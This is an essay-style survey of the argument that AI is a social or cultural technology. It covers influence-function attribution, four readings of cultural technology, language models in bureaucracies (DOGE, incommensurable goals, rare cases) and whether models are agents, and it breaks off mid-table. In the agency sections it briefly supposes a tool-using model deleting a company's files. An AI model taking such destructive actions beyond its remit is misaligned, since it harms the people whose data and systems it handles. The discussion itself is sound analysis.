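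Later researchers have tested whether the highest-scoring documents are the right ones. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues removed every sentence with a chosen property from a training corpus. The property was either a grammatical construction or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left, to confirm that the removed sentences had taught the property. Then they checked whether three versions of the method picked out those sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property itself, and the results varied with the property, model size and version of the method. The models were small, in the style of GPT-2 (2019), and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

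Facts are the harder case. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Ruis and colleagues on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones only 30 to 55 per cent of the time. In another 2025 study, Chang and colleagues found that an influence method did worse than a keyword ranking at finding text that states a fact.

Part of the trouble is that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, and developers of neural networks rarely train for that long. The effect of removing one document also varies with the random choices made in retraining, so even the exact answer is unstable. Checking by retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applied influence functions to grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for this check (a GPU-hour is one hour of computation on one specialised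 chip).

Redundancy is a further problem with the job letter. If a thousand people wrote nearly the same opening sentence, removing any one of their letters from the corpus changes almost nothing, although removing all of them might change the output a lot. *TiKMiX* partly addresses this by estimating the influence of a whole group of documents at once. An engineer with access to the parameters and the corpus can therefore probably show that job letters as a class shaped the applicant's letter, but cannot show with any confidence that Mrs Jones's letter did. The applicant and Mrs Jones can show neither, because they lack that access.

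### Four accounts of what lies behind the text

In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, published on 18 August 2025, Farrell roughly sketched four ways of reading the claim that language models are cultural technologies. He did not rule on which is right, but said he was closest to the first. Under each reading, the applicant is dealing with someone or something different.

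Gopnikists think he is dealing with the people who worked out how to write such letters. Gopnik and her colleagues Yiu and Kosoy see culture mainly as a store of useful knowledge that people acquired by experiment. Farrell and Shalizi add Simon's interest in how large systems simplify, and Evans studies how models reveal parts of culture that nobody could see before.

Farrell calls the second reading interactionism and associates it with the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. They think that culture changes as it spreads, because people reshape what they hear to suit their minds. A story, for example, loses its awkward parts as it passes from person to person. From birth, people expect speech to come from someone who means something by it. The anthropologist Scott Atran similarly explains belief in gods by a tendency to detect agents, which is so sensitive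 that people see faces in clouds. On this view, the applicant feels that he is dealing with somebody because his mind imagines a person there.

Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby would say that someone using a large language model is dealing with language itself, whatever any particular speaker meant by it. Weatherby worries about offices, where a model needs only a prompt to turn any table of data into prose, or any prose back into data. Ted Underwood starts from a similar position but is more hopeful about the results.

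The fourth reading comes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who describe models as playing roles. They illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. A human player thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a model can answer without having one fixed in advance. Each answer rules out some objects, and at the end the model names one that fits all its answers. In the same way, the applicant is dealing with a character, the helpful careers adviser, who becomes more definite as the conversation goes on.

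Only Gopnikism gives Farrell and Shalizi the social relation they need, because it connects users to particular people. The interactionists can explain why users overlook those people. Structuralism is more of a rival, since a structuralist could say that the earlier applicants did not invent their formulas either, so tracing a phrase back to them only finds other users of the same system. This reply is fairly strong for boilerplate, because job letters repeat one another, but much weaker for an unusual piece of code that one programmer worked out and posted.

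### Producers, distributors and owners

Authors may want something in return for their work. Farrell and colleagues see a conflict in every cultural technology between the people who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers gain when manuscripts are cheap, and writers gain when distribution is cheap. Digital copying had sharpened this conflict before language models, and the article cites the crises in local newspapers and academic journals.

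Programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow aren't paid, but people thank them, and employers may notice their names. If a chatbot gives the same answers, the people asking never reach the programmers' pages, and the programmers lose that recognition. They may then stop posting, and in a few years AI developers would have less material about new software to train models on. This would hurt the distributors too, but each would rather a competitor paid the programmers.

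Farrell and colleagues argue that the central ownership of large models makes the problem more serious, because the owners may find it easier to take the gains at others' expense. An author whose text is already in a training corpus can no longer withhold it, as a novelist can when they dislike a publisher's terms and try another. Some of that text was included without permission, and Shalizi notes that the sources include large collections of pirated novels. Concentration might also reduce the problem, since a single dominant owner would have more reason than any of ten rivals to keep programmers posting. The article gives no figures for either effect, so its forecast rests on the precedents.

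Sindlinger and colleagues list credit and compensation for rights holders among the uses of tracing outputs to training data. Paying by influence score would be hard to defend at present because the scores often miss the documents that state a fact. It would also pay each of the thousand letter writers almost nothing, since the model could do without any one of them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would be fairer. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors might have joined, so a thousand interchangeable letters would split the credit equally, though someone would still have to make the model's owners pay.

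### How far the likeness to markets goes

Farrell and colleagues write that large models do for written culture what large-scale markets do for the economy. Both condense scattered knowledge into something a stranger can use, though people take part in them in different ways.

Buyers and sellers respond to one another through prices, and even if they don't know each other, they know they are in a market. Most people who wrote the text used to train language models didn't know it would be used that way. Someone who posted her successful job letter on a forum in 2009 was helping its other members. She cannot raise her price now, and she gets no signal that thousands of applicants are using what she wrote through a language model.

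Some people take part knowingly. Developers pay raters, and users can see the answers their prompts produce. People who write online can also guess that a company may train a model on their writing, and some already write with that in mind. As more people do so, online writers will become more like traders. For now, a census is a closer comparison than a market, although people fill in census forms themselves and can complain about the categories.

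The market system also has no owner, so nobody can switch off prices. Particular marketplaces do have owners, and the Chicago Board of Trade could set the grades for everyone who traded there. The owner of a model can similarly change its hidden instructions overnight, charge more for it or withdraw it. Several companies sell models, so no one controls the whole supply, and Farrell and Shalizi expect power to be less concentrated if small, cheap models can do much of the work of the largest. Still, each model resembles a privately run marketplace more than it resembles "the market". People harmed by a model can at least identify a company to sue, unlike a farmer ruined by the price of wheat.

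### Relations that look like things

In 2026 Compact published an essay on why people miss the human relations behind these systems. It calls Farrell and Shalizi's effort "both correct and helpful" and tries to fill a gap in their argument. They say that a myth about superhuman machines has hidden what language models are, but they hardly explain why the myth caught on. The essay explains this with Lukács's idea that capitalism makes relations between people look like things. On this account, a machine that wakes up and rules its makers is the purest form of that illusion, so it is the version of the Singularity that a capitalist society would favour.

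In support, the Compact essay observes that Vernor Vinge also described a route to the Singularity through closer links between people and computers, and that this route fits what has happened since 1993 better than machines waking up does. Yet "Singularity" now usually means machines waking up. The essay also says that technology industry leaders believe the myth most firmly while the public is wary of it, and it hopes this wariness could become a political force.

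The interactionists have a competing explanation that does not depend on capitalism. People saw minds in thunder long before anyone worked for a wage, and a chatbot, unlike thunder, replies to them. This explains the ordinary user's impression better than Lukács does, and it predicts that people would see a mind in a publicly owned chatbot too. It explains less well why the belief is strongest among the people who build the machines. Compact's theory offers one explanation for that, and a simpler one is that the builders have a financial interest in the belief. They may also have seen their systems do things that a card catalogue could not.

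## What happens when language models enter bureaucracies and markets

The belief that machines can think has already influenced people in government. If software can do any office job, a leader can use it to replace officials who misread, delay or resist orders. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi argue that this idea is wrong about what officials do. They use bureaucracy as the main test of their claim that AI is a social technology.

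### Orders without distortion

Dean Ball wrote *Where We Are Headed* (2025) shortly before he joined the White House, where he was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He describes how a chief executive's instruction loses some fidelity at each layer of management, because managers may misinterpret it, ignore it, carry it out half-heartedly or comply maliciously. Ball expects software agents to end this problem for many business processes, with up to millions of agents readily doing what managers tell them. He notes that the technology was arriving just as Republicans were promoting the "unitary executive", the theory that the president exercises his powers absolutely.

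Ball also strongly doubted that agents would fully automate jobs within a few years, because even 99 per cent reliability is "in a different galaxy" from 100. Arithmetic supports him. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task without error about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. The order would reach the agent intact, but the agent could still distort it while carrying it out.

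Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, give a more careful version. Like Farrell and Shalizi, they build on Simon's point that officials have limited time, memory and attention. They define AGI as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They imagine two ways it could be used in government. A single vast system could run a whole agency through one interface and launch copies of itself as needed, or separate agents could fill the offices of a traditional hierarchy and work faster and more predictably than people. In both cases, they expect agencies to follow legislators' instructions more reliably.

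Their best example is the US tax authority, which audits a high share of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. One reason is that the authority's automated system can handle only simple returns, like those of these claimants. A more capable system could take claimants' circumstances into account and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

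Bullock and colleagues think perfect obedience would have drawbacks. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to govern and one strong enough to oppress, and worry that AI could push a country out of it on either side. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through empty junctions, as human drivers do. The law forbids this mainly so that police officers can use their discretion, but software makes every violation visible. They also think that if people do manage to control AI, the gravest danger may be centralised control. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock adds that governments also take a risk by adopting AI too slowly, because bad actors could get ahead of them.

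Much of their optimism follows from their definition of AGI, because a system that matches skilled adults at nearly all cognitive work will also match them at most administration. Farrell and Shalizi reply that no plausible AGI developed from current technology could replace bureaucracy in this way.

### DOGE

Some people acted on the idea before anyone had built the system. Weiss and Lindop (2025) quote Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, the first heads of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), promising "mass headcount reductions across the federal bureaucracy". In January 2025 Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, published a post called "DOGEmaxing", in which he looked forward to software taking over the work of the state.

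According to Farrell and Shalizi, DOGE tried to use language models and agents for many open-ended tasks, often very badly. The reports they cite include an April 2025 one in Wired about a college student whom DOGE had put in charge of using AI to rewrite regulations. Soon after Trump's re-election, one of the two asked a person close to DOGE whether firing many expert employees would harm national security. The person said it would not, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

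DOGE is good evidence of what people may do when they expect AGI soon, but weaker evidence of what AI does to a bureaucracy. Farrell and Shalizi judge its work from press reports rather than a before-and-after comparison, and they accept that the cuts had many causes. The reasoning of the person close to DOGE was still dangerous, because a government that follows it loses its experts now for a system that may come later.

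### Goals with no common measure

Farrell and Shalizi's main objection is that most agencies serve several goals, and nobody has a unit in which to compare them. This objection would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake. Their examples come from Simon and two colleagues. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs programme of the Depression, had to choose between spending that would revive the economy and immediate help for the unemployed. The War Production Board had to balance military and civilian needs during the Second World War.

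Suppose a works agency gives its options marks out of 10 for immediate relief and for economic recovery. Option A, hiring thousands of people to tidy parks, scores 8 and 2. Option B, building a dam, scores 4 and 7. If the two goals count equally, the dam wins:

A: (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 2) = 5.0
B: (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 7) = 5.5

If relief has a weight of 0.7 and recovery 0.3, the parks win:

A: (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 2) = 6.2
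B: (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 7) = 4.9

The preferred project changes when the weight on relief passes 5/9 (about 0.56). An optimiser can find the best option for any given weights and discard an option that is worse on both goals, but it cannot determine the weights. Farrell and Shalizi quote the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht on this point: "you can't optimize a trade-off". Equal weights are no more neutral than any others. If the agency marks recovery out of 5 instead of 10, the parks score 8 for relief and 1 for recovery, and the dam scores 4 and 3.5. Equal weights now favour the parks by 4.5 to 3.75, although neither project has changed.

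A president could decide how much weight each goal gets and order every agent to apply those weights, roughly as Ball's picture requires. But leaders rarely have complete, stable weights, and new conflicts between goals appear at every level as officials carry out a policy. Simon and his colleagues wrote that the chain from means to ends is "seldom an integrated, completely connected chain". Farrell and Shalizi add that Trump's goals change so much that it might be easier to train a machine to produce good art than to follow them.

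The argument shows that a machine could not find the objectively best policy, but not that it would balance goals worse than an official does. A language model asked to choose between the parks and the dam will give an answer with reasons. Farrell and Shalizi object that there is no general way to measure how well it chose, or to improve its choices over time, but nobody can measure how well the official chose either. The stronger reason to prefer the official is that voters, courts and legislators can hold people responsible for a choice. Bullock and colleagues concede that nobody can punish an AI the way they would a human offender, and they expect some people to keep wanting humans to make decisions that carry moral weight.

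### Coordination without a commander

The picture of orders travelling down a chain also leaves out mutual adjustment, which, according to Lindblom, may account for most of the coordination in a big organisation. Suppose a city's roads department plans to resurface a street in May, and its water department plans to dig it up in June. An engineer in one office phones the other, and they postpone the resurfacing until July without the mayor ever hearing about it.

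Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents in different agencies to bargain with one another in much this way, and Lindblom's argument does not rule that out. But an agent that puts off the resurfacing until July has departed from the plan the mayor approved. Leaders get the undistorted command that Ball describes only if agents carry out instructions exactly, rather than adjusting them as officials do. Farrell and Shalizi point out that leeway to adjust instructions often improves results, because junior officials know about local circumstances that their superiors don't. It also gives some officials room for mistakes or misconduct.

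Language models may help most with coordination between units at the same level of an organization. They are very good at translating between jargons, such as those that hamper joint operations between branches of the US armed services. Farrell and Shalizi expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks on average, but they warn that some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches work. In a hypothetical case, one service might call a unit "ready" when it can depart within a day, and another only when it can fight on arrival. A fluent translation could hide this difference until the operation began.

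### Officials who learn what the machine reads

China's central officials have long struggled to find out what their subordinates are doing. They have used crude statistics such as provincial economic growth to decide which administrators to reward and which to sideline, so administrators have learned to manipulate the statistics. Local officials have also stopped people from taking complaints to the central party.

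A language model that read every internal document and wrote assessments of provincial administrators might give the centre a clearer view. But the administrators would soon learn what it read, and an official whose career depended on its assessment could order his staff to write documents that flattered him. Farrell and Shalizi do not predict which side would gain. They think the outcome depends on details of the technology and how people use and respond to it.

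Models could also apply a leader's general aims to situations that no leader had considered. An official could ask one how "dual circulation", a Chinese economic strategy, applies to ball-bearing factories, and it would give a detailed and plausible answer even if the party had never issued guidance on them. A senior US defence official already wants Pentagon staff to use agents to check proposed actions against the national defense strategy. But a model's answer can depend on the wording of the question, so an official could keep rephrasing it until the model approved what he already wanted to do. Training that keeps a model in line with official doctrine can also hide problems from the officials who rely on it. Chinese models already avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

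The political scientist Eddie Yang has pointed out that repression also makes it harder for authoritarian states to predict unrest with AI, because it removes the behaviour a model would need to learn from. In a region where 1,000 people would join a protest if one began, the police might arrest 50 who say so online, and the other 950 would then keep quiet. A model trained on the 50 would learn to recognise outspoken critics, whom the police could find anyway, but would have no examples of the people who kept quiet.

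In his earlier summary of Yang's work, which a reader quotes on Programmable Mutter, Farrell wrote that the Chinese techniques predict trouble poorly "without data from other sources". A state with other kinds of data might therefore do better. Farrell and Shalizi also accept that AI makes it easier for authoritarian states to monitor citizens at scale. That monitoring may frighten people into obedience even if the state can't predict trouble.

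### Unusual cases

Statistical models handle rare situations poorly, which matters more in government than in most uses because people with unusual cases often have nowhere else to go. In a 2019 paper, Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein compared street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, with the "street-level algorithms" that now make some of their decisions. An official uses a strange case to refine their understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with misplaced confidence.

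Suppose a woman whose house has burned down applies for a benefit that requires a fixed address. A clerk can see that the rule exists to stop people claiming in two places, and that she is not doing so. An algorithm trained on thousands of past claims may detect only that most people without a valid address were ineligible.

Daniel Berliner makes a related argument about public comments, which agencies collect before they finalise new rules. Language models are good at grouping comments by theme but poor at detecting rare and unexpected points, which are often the most valuable. If three out of 10,000 comments are from nurses who have noticed that a draft rule would ban a device that rural clinics need, a summary of the main themes would probably omit all three. Berliner fears that officials who rely on such summaries will lock in existing political inequalities.

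Farrell and Shalizi extend the argument to language models and to kinds of AI not yet invented, because every statistical model does worse in rare cases in order to do better on average. They are right that some loss will always remain, but they go too far if they mean that it will always be serious. Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote before ChatGPT about algorithms with a fixed boundary, whereas a language model can read the woman's letter about the fire. An agency can also have a model read every comment separately and flag anything new, though the model might still miss the nurses' point.

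Newer models will probably miss fewer unusual cases. Bullock and colleagues say that current models sometimes struggle with novel situations, but expect them to improve as they become more general. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, cite research in which people outperform machines on rare medical diagnoses, and also expect the human advantage to shrink. Astra's success at unfamiliar games supports this expectation, although benefit claims are much less clear-cut than games with fixed rules.

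Human officials also miss unusual cases. A clerk with a long queue may apply the address rule without reading the letter, and a small team with 10,000 comments will skim them. A fair comparison would therefore give models and officials the same unusual cases and count the errors each makes.

Even that comparison would leave out appeals. Suppose a clerk wrongly refuses 10 per cent of unusual claims, and a second clerk, who hears the appeals, independently makes the same mistake 10 per cent of the time. Only 1 per cent of unusual claimants lose twice. If a model wrongly refuses just 5 per cent but also hears the appeals, and makes the same mistake on the same facts, then 5 per cent lose twice, although the model makes half as many errors as the clerk. Real clerks share rules and training, so their mistakes are less independent than this. Bullock and colleagues raise the same worry about repeated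 mistakes when many agencies share a model. Giving the appeals to people, or to a very different model, would reduce the problem.

### Measurements from offices

Neither side bases its case on a controlled trial of a language model inside a government agency. The closest evidence that Bullock and colleagues describe is a field evaluation of a tax fraud detection system that was not a language model. Inspectors confirmed that firms the system flagged as fraudulent did not exist, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in acting against them because it had no clear procedure for following up. This fits Farrell and Shalizi's view, since better information did not fix the organisation.

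Bullock and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 750 management consultants. On average, those with AI assistance completed 12.2 per cent more tasks than a control group, and the quality of their work was over 40 per cent higher. But on tasks beyond the AI's abilities, it could make their work worse. An agency would face the same difficulty, because its staff would have to know which cases the model could not handle. The experiment predates current models, which have different limits.

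In 2023, the US government began keeping an inventory of its AI uses, which soon listed over 1,000. Most produced data, condensed it or helped people make decisions. As of early 2025, Bullock and colleagues found no agents on the list that complete varied and complex tasks by themselves. So the agents that Ball's forecast depends on had barely begun to work in government when he made it.

### Whether models can carry what prices leave out

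The price of lithium leaves out what a mine manager knows about a flood, the machinery and the people who can repair it. If AI could gather such knowledge in one place, it would weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people who have that knowledge rather than to a central authority.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig test this with a model of a company that has a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom might run a café. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. They divide the profits by the Shapley value, averaging over the orders in which the three might join. Two managers cannot cooperate without headquarters. A manager's reward for a little extra effort is then

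if headquarters owns the cafés: (1/3)G + (1/6)λv
if she owns her café: (1/3)G + (1/6)v + (1/2)αv

G is what the effort adds when all three cooperate, and v is what it adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café. The multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures the gain from directing both cafés together, and α is the share of v she could produce alone. The coefficients come from the six orders in which the three can join. In two she joins last, in one she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in three she joins before headquarters and has only her own café.

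Subtracting one line from the other shows that she has more reason to make the effort under central ownership if

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. If a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), the gain from coordination would have to exceed 60 per cent.

The result changes if each manager's knowledge stays in her head. The other café then adds nothing without its manager's knowledge, so λ disappears from the first line and local ownership is better. This is an algebraic version of Hayek's argument. But if AI can copy what the manager knows, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café, and the original condition applies again.

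Headquarters also has to be able to process the knowledge. If it can handle only K of N cafés, the condition for identical managers becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés, an α of 0.2 and the capacity to handle 20 of them, λ would have to exceed about 6. If AI raised that capacity to 80, λ would have to exceed only about 1.5.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their prediction with examples from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart used a private satellite network to track sales in every store, and its head office decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of US retail sales and employment fell from roughly half to a third.

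This all happened before language models, and other forces also favoured big chains. The examples show that information technology can help headquarters take over decisions, but neither company needed to capture much tacit knowledge. Mrs. Fields used forecasts of customer traffic, and Walmart used sales records.

Evidence about tacit knowledge is more recent and less settled. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites a study by Cho and colleagues in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and helped pass it on. *Hivemind* (2026) presents a system in which one employee's AI agent can search the stored memories of a colleague's agent. Each person's knowledge stays in a separate store, so copying know-how need not centralise it, whereas Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume it will when coordination matters enough. *Hivemind* also discusses an objection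 by the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Georg von Krogh that people share tacit knowledge only where they trust one another, and that software cannot create that trust.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) drew a more sceptical conclusion from Hayek, in an essay also published in the Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work*. Hayek wrote that the knowledge he had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and Acemoglu concluded that even an all-powerful language model could not handle it. That conclusion is hasty, because a model can learn from transcripts and recordings of people at work as well as from tables. Acemoglu's other worry, that a few very large companies were developing the technology, is more convincing. If people increasingly get information through those companies' models, markets may stop being a decentralised way of using information, whether or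 not the models can capture the knowledge Hayek described.

Incentives are a problem even if the copying works. When headquarters owns the café and the manager's knowledge, she loses the (1/2)αv that her effort would have earned her independently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that centralisation can discourage people from developing their skills, in which case the model would have less new knowledge to copy. The manager also risks little by telling the system that her café needs more staff than it does, whereas a trader who acts on a false belief loses money.

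Farrell and Shalizi agree with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that language models can bring scattered knowledge together. Papers in a Nebraska field office might become valuable when combined with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. But each of those sources is already a simplification, and the model simplifies them again when it combines them. Officials would see much more than before, but with new gaps they might not notice.

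### The "hesitant bet"

Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be less easy to control than critics fear and supporters hope. Nobody knows exactly how a model simplifies what it reads, so leaders will find it hard to bias its decisions precisely. Officials will also struggle to make up for information the model has discarded if they cannot tell what it was.

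The bet is more plausible for thousands of small decisions than for a few sensitive topics. A government can train a model to avoid questions about Tiananmen Square, and Farrell and Shalizi expect that kind of training to improve. It would be much harder to make a model favour one group of benefit claimants in every case without side effects, or even to confirm that it was doing so.

The same opacity would make it harder for citizens to object. Nineteenth-century farmers struggled to explain how grain grading cheated them, but they could at least recognize one another as farmers. People whom a model treats badly might share only a way of phrasing their letters, so they would have great difficulty finding one another.

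## Whether language models are agents

Ball's forecast and DOGE's plans both depend on software that can take an order, work out the steps and carry them out. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi called it a "category error", a mistake about what kind of thing something is, to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". If they are right, evidence about how much models can do is irrelevant, because no improvement would turn one into an agent.

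### The argument against agency

Most of the reasoning comes from Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, with the last step from the *Science* article:

1. Developers fit a language model to a large body of text, so that it reproduces the distribution of that text.
2. A prompt conditions that distribution, and the output is a sample from it.
3. A prompt that tells the model to be an agent therefore yields the sort of text that follows a description of an agent. Producing such text is not the same as having an agent's goals.
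4. More data and computing power only improve the estimate of the same distribution, so scaling does not change any of this.

Shalizi concludes that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that they "don't even have goals in the way in which a thermostat" does. He thinks they seem to have them mainly because of autoregression, or next-token prediction, and partly because of "wishful mnemonics". These are names that programmers choose for abilities they hope a program has, such as "reasoning" for a stretch of generated text.

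In their *Science* article, Farrell and colleagues instead list what intelligent agents do: they perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models as evidence accumulates, and design new goals. Large models, they argue, just sample and generate, without any conception of truth or falsity. But they acknowledge that some roboticists are trying to build systems with these abilities, that "there is no reason, in principle, why an artificial system could not do so", and that human brains already do. Their claim is therefore about how large models are built, which developers can change, so "category error" sounds too strong.

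The argument that a language model has no goals because it only produces text about agents is hardest to defend when the model uses tools. If a character in a novel types a command to delete a company's files, nothing is deleted, but when a model in a tool loop outputs the same command, the surrounding program runs it and deletes the files. Similarly, a model that very accurately predicts a grandmaster's next chess move is only producing text in the style of a grandmaster, but it will beat nearly everyone. Its opponent may be right that it has no wish to win, but still has to defend against its moves as if it did.

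### Why people see minds in markets and chatbots

If language models are not agents, many people are mistaken about them, and Farrell tries to explain why in his Programmable Mutter essay on Kevin Roose. He starts with markets. "Idols of the Marketplace", an essay by Francis Spufford, who wrote *Red Plenty*, is about people who imagine the market as a giant reasoning machine or, especially in America, as God's providence at work. Spufford is a Christian and regards this as idolatry, so he describes markets as the Psalms describe idols, which have mouths but do not speak. He blames the mistake on the trickiness of language. Farrell thinks there must be more to it, because people keep making the same mistake about very different technologies.

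Farrell takes the rest of the explanation from Sperber and Atran. Sperber argues that when beliefs converge as they spread, even though listeners reshape what they hear, the reason is often that human brains pull people towards the same ideas, which he calls attractors. The tendency to detect agents, which Atran describes, is one such pull. Atran thinks natural selection made it very sensitive, and an example with invented numbers shows why it might have. If running from a harmless rustle in the grass does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a rustle made by a leopard does 100, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1 in 101. Animals that follow this rule will often run when there is no leopard. Farrell expects people to be especially quick to detect an agent in something that speaks and gives plausible motives for its "actions".

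Farrell calls this argument "plausibly devastating" for rationalists who expect a Singularity, but explaining a belief does not refute it. Atran is an agnostic, and says his account of why people believe in gods leaves open whether any exist. The agency detector he describes also correctly identifies dogs, burglars and other people. That it is easily triggered shows only that the feeling of talking to somebody is poor evidence that somebody is there. This weakens the case based on Roose's late-night impression, but not arguments based on how engineers train a model or what it does.

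Farrell also conflates being conscious with having goals when he asks why people mistake models for "self-conscious agents, with their own goals and desires". A thermostat has a goal of sorts, but few people think it is conscious. Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question from whether it pursues goals, and a much harder one.

### Training on results

The claim that a model reproduces the distribution of its training text stops being accurate once developers reward it for completed tasks. One standard way of writing the effect of such rewards gives each possible answer *y* a new probability *q*:

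q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/τ)

Here *p* is the answer's probability before the rewards are applied, *R* is its reward, and a smaller τ makes the rewards count for more. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers to a programming problem work, and that working answers earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn nothing. If τ is 0.2, the formula multiplies the weight of the working answers by about 148, which raises their share from 10 per cent to 94 per cent.

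Shalizi himself writes about "tilting" a distribution in this way and thinks the possibilities are huge. As he could point out, the tilted model is still a probability model, and a prompt still draws a sample from it. But after the rewards, the model writes a given answer because the answer works, rather than because people usually write it.

People often explain purposeful behaviour by its results, but the same kind of explanation can apply to things without purposes. A moth's wings look like bark because birds ate the moths that stood out, but no moth is trying to look like bark. Rewards could similarly shape a model's behaviour to serve a purpose the model doesn't have. Training on results therefore removes one reason to deny that models have goals, but it doesn't show that they have any.

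Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They describe language models before reinforcement learning as dynamical systems (systems whose state changes step by step according to a rule) but not as optimizers, which steer towards the best value of some quantity. Developers have to train a model to act as an optimizer. This supports Shalizi's view of base models but leaves open whether the products are agents.

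It also weakens the point about scale. Farrell and colleagues could be right that scaling alone would never produce an agent, but developers also added task rewards and tool loops.

### The thermostat's standard

A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and then measures again. A model in a tool loop can do something very similar with a computer program. It runs a test, reads the error message, edits the code and runs the test again until it passes. The passing test corresponds to the thermostat's setting. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, an essay critical of the industry, Salvaggio (2026) grants that agentic systems can keep rewriting code "until the code works", but he warns against reading thoughtful intent into the code they write.

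The looped model's next edit depends on what the test actually returned, and a different error message will usually lead to a different edit. If the model were only telling a story about a programmer, the bug might be fixed on the third attempt regardless of what was happening on any real computer. By the standard Shalizi chose, which is a low one, his denial is therefore wrong about a model in a loop.

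The goal, such as it is, belongs to the whole system rather than to the model alone. A defender of the claim that "the model has no goals" can reply that the surrounding program supplies the loop and the user supplies the target, and that without them the model would output some text and stop. But a thermostat also needs someone to set its dial and a boiler to produce heat. The claim may therefore be true of a file of parameters, although the product that people use does have goals.

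In a footnote, Shalizi jokes that a language model does have one goal, which is to forget the prompt. A model can use only a limited stretch of text at a time, so if it writes for long enough, the prompt drops out. With each token, the output drifts, on average, a little closer to an equilibrium, the mixture of text the model produces when left to itself. Shalizi admits that this is not what people mean by a model's goals. The argument also applies only to a model writing alone. In a tool loop, new text keeps arriving from outside and interrupts the drift.

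### What counts as an agent

How much a thermostat's goal matters depends on the meaning of "agent", which AI researchers have argued about for decades. *Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, collects some of the definitions from the 1990s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that people can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. A thermostat meets this definition, and so does a language model with tools. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency, which requires independence, initiative, responsiveness and some social ability, from a strong one, which also requires humanlike mental states. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required an agent to pursue "its own agenda", so a coding model is a doubtful case, because the user supplies its agenda.

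The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for beliefs and desires that doesn't depend on what is inside a system. An observer taking what he called the intentional stance treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are reliable, then for Dennett the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it does. He was willing to apply this even to a thermostat, though its behavior can easily be predicted without the intentional stance.

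Predicting behavior from beliefs and goals is much more useful with a coding model. Saying that the model wants the test to pass and thinks the fault is in the date function is a good way to predict which file it will open next, and nobody could make that prediction by working through billions of parameters. The method works badly on a base model, which only continues text. By Dennett's test, researchers can therefore measure the extent to which a model is an agent.

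Gopnik's standard for agency is a child who explores the world without being asked and changes her mind about it. The *Science* article similarly requires agents to design novel goals. A looped model sets itself intermediate goals, as Astra did when it wrote a program to test its predictions in a maze game. But someone else gave it the game, whereas children also invent their own. By this standard, the claim that language models are not agents is still mostly true.

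This standard also gives the least guidance about what a system will do with access to a company's files. A system could delete them without curiosity, as long as it had a target and a way of getting closer to it.

### Committees and companies

Comparing language models with institutions makes the models look less like agents only if institutions are not agents. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some institutions are. On their account, an agent must represent how things are, have motivations about how they should be, and be able to act on both. They think a group can meet these conditions in its own right, because its view can differ from its members' views.

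Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to dismiss an employee. Under the rules, it must dismiss him if he took money from the firm and nobody had authorised it, and not otherwise.

| Member | Did he take it? | Was it unauthorised? | Dismiss him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
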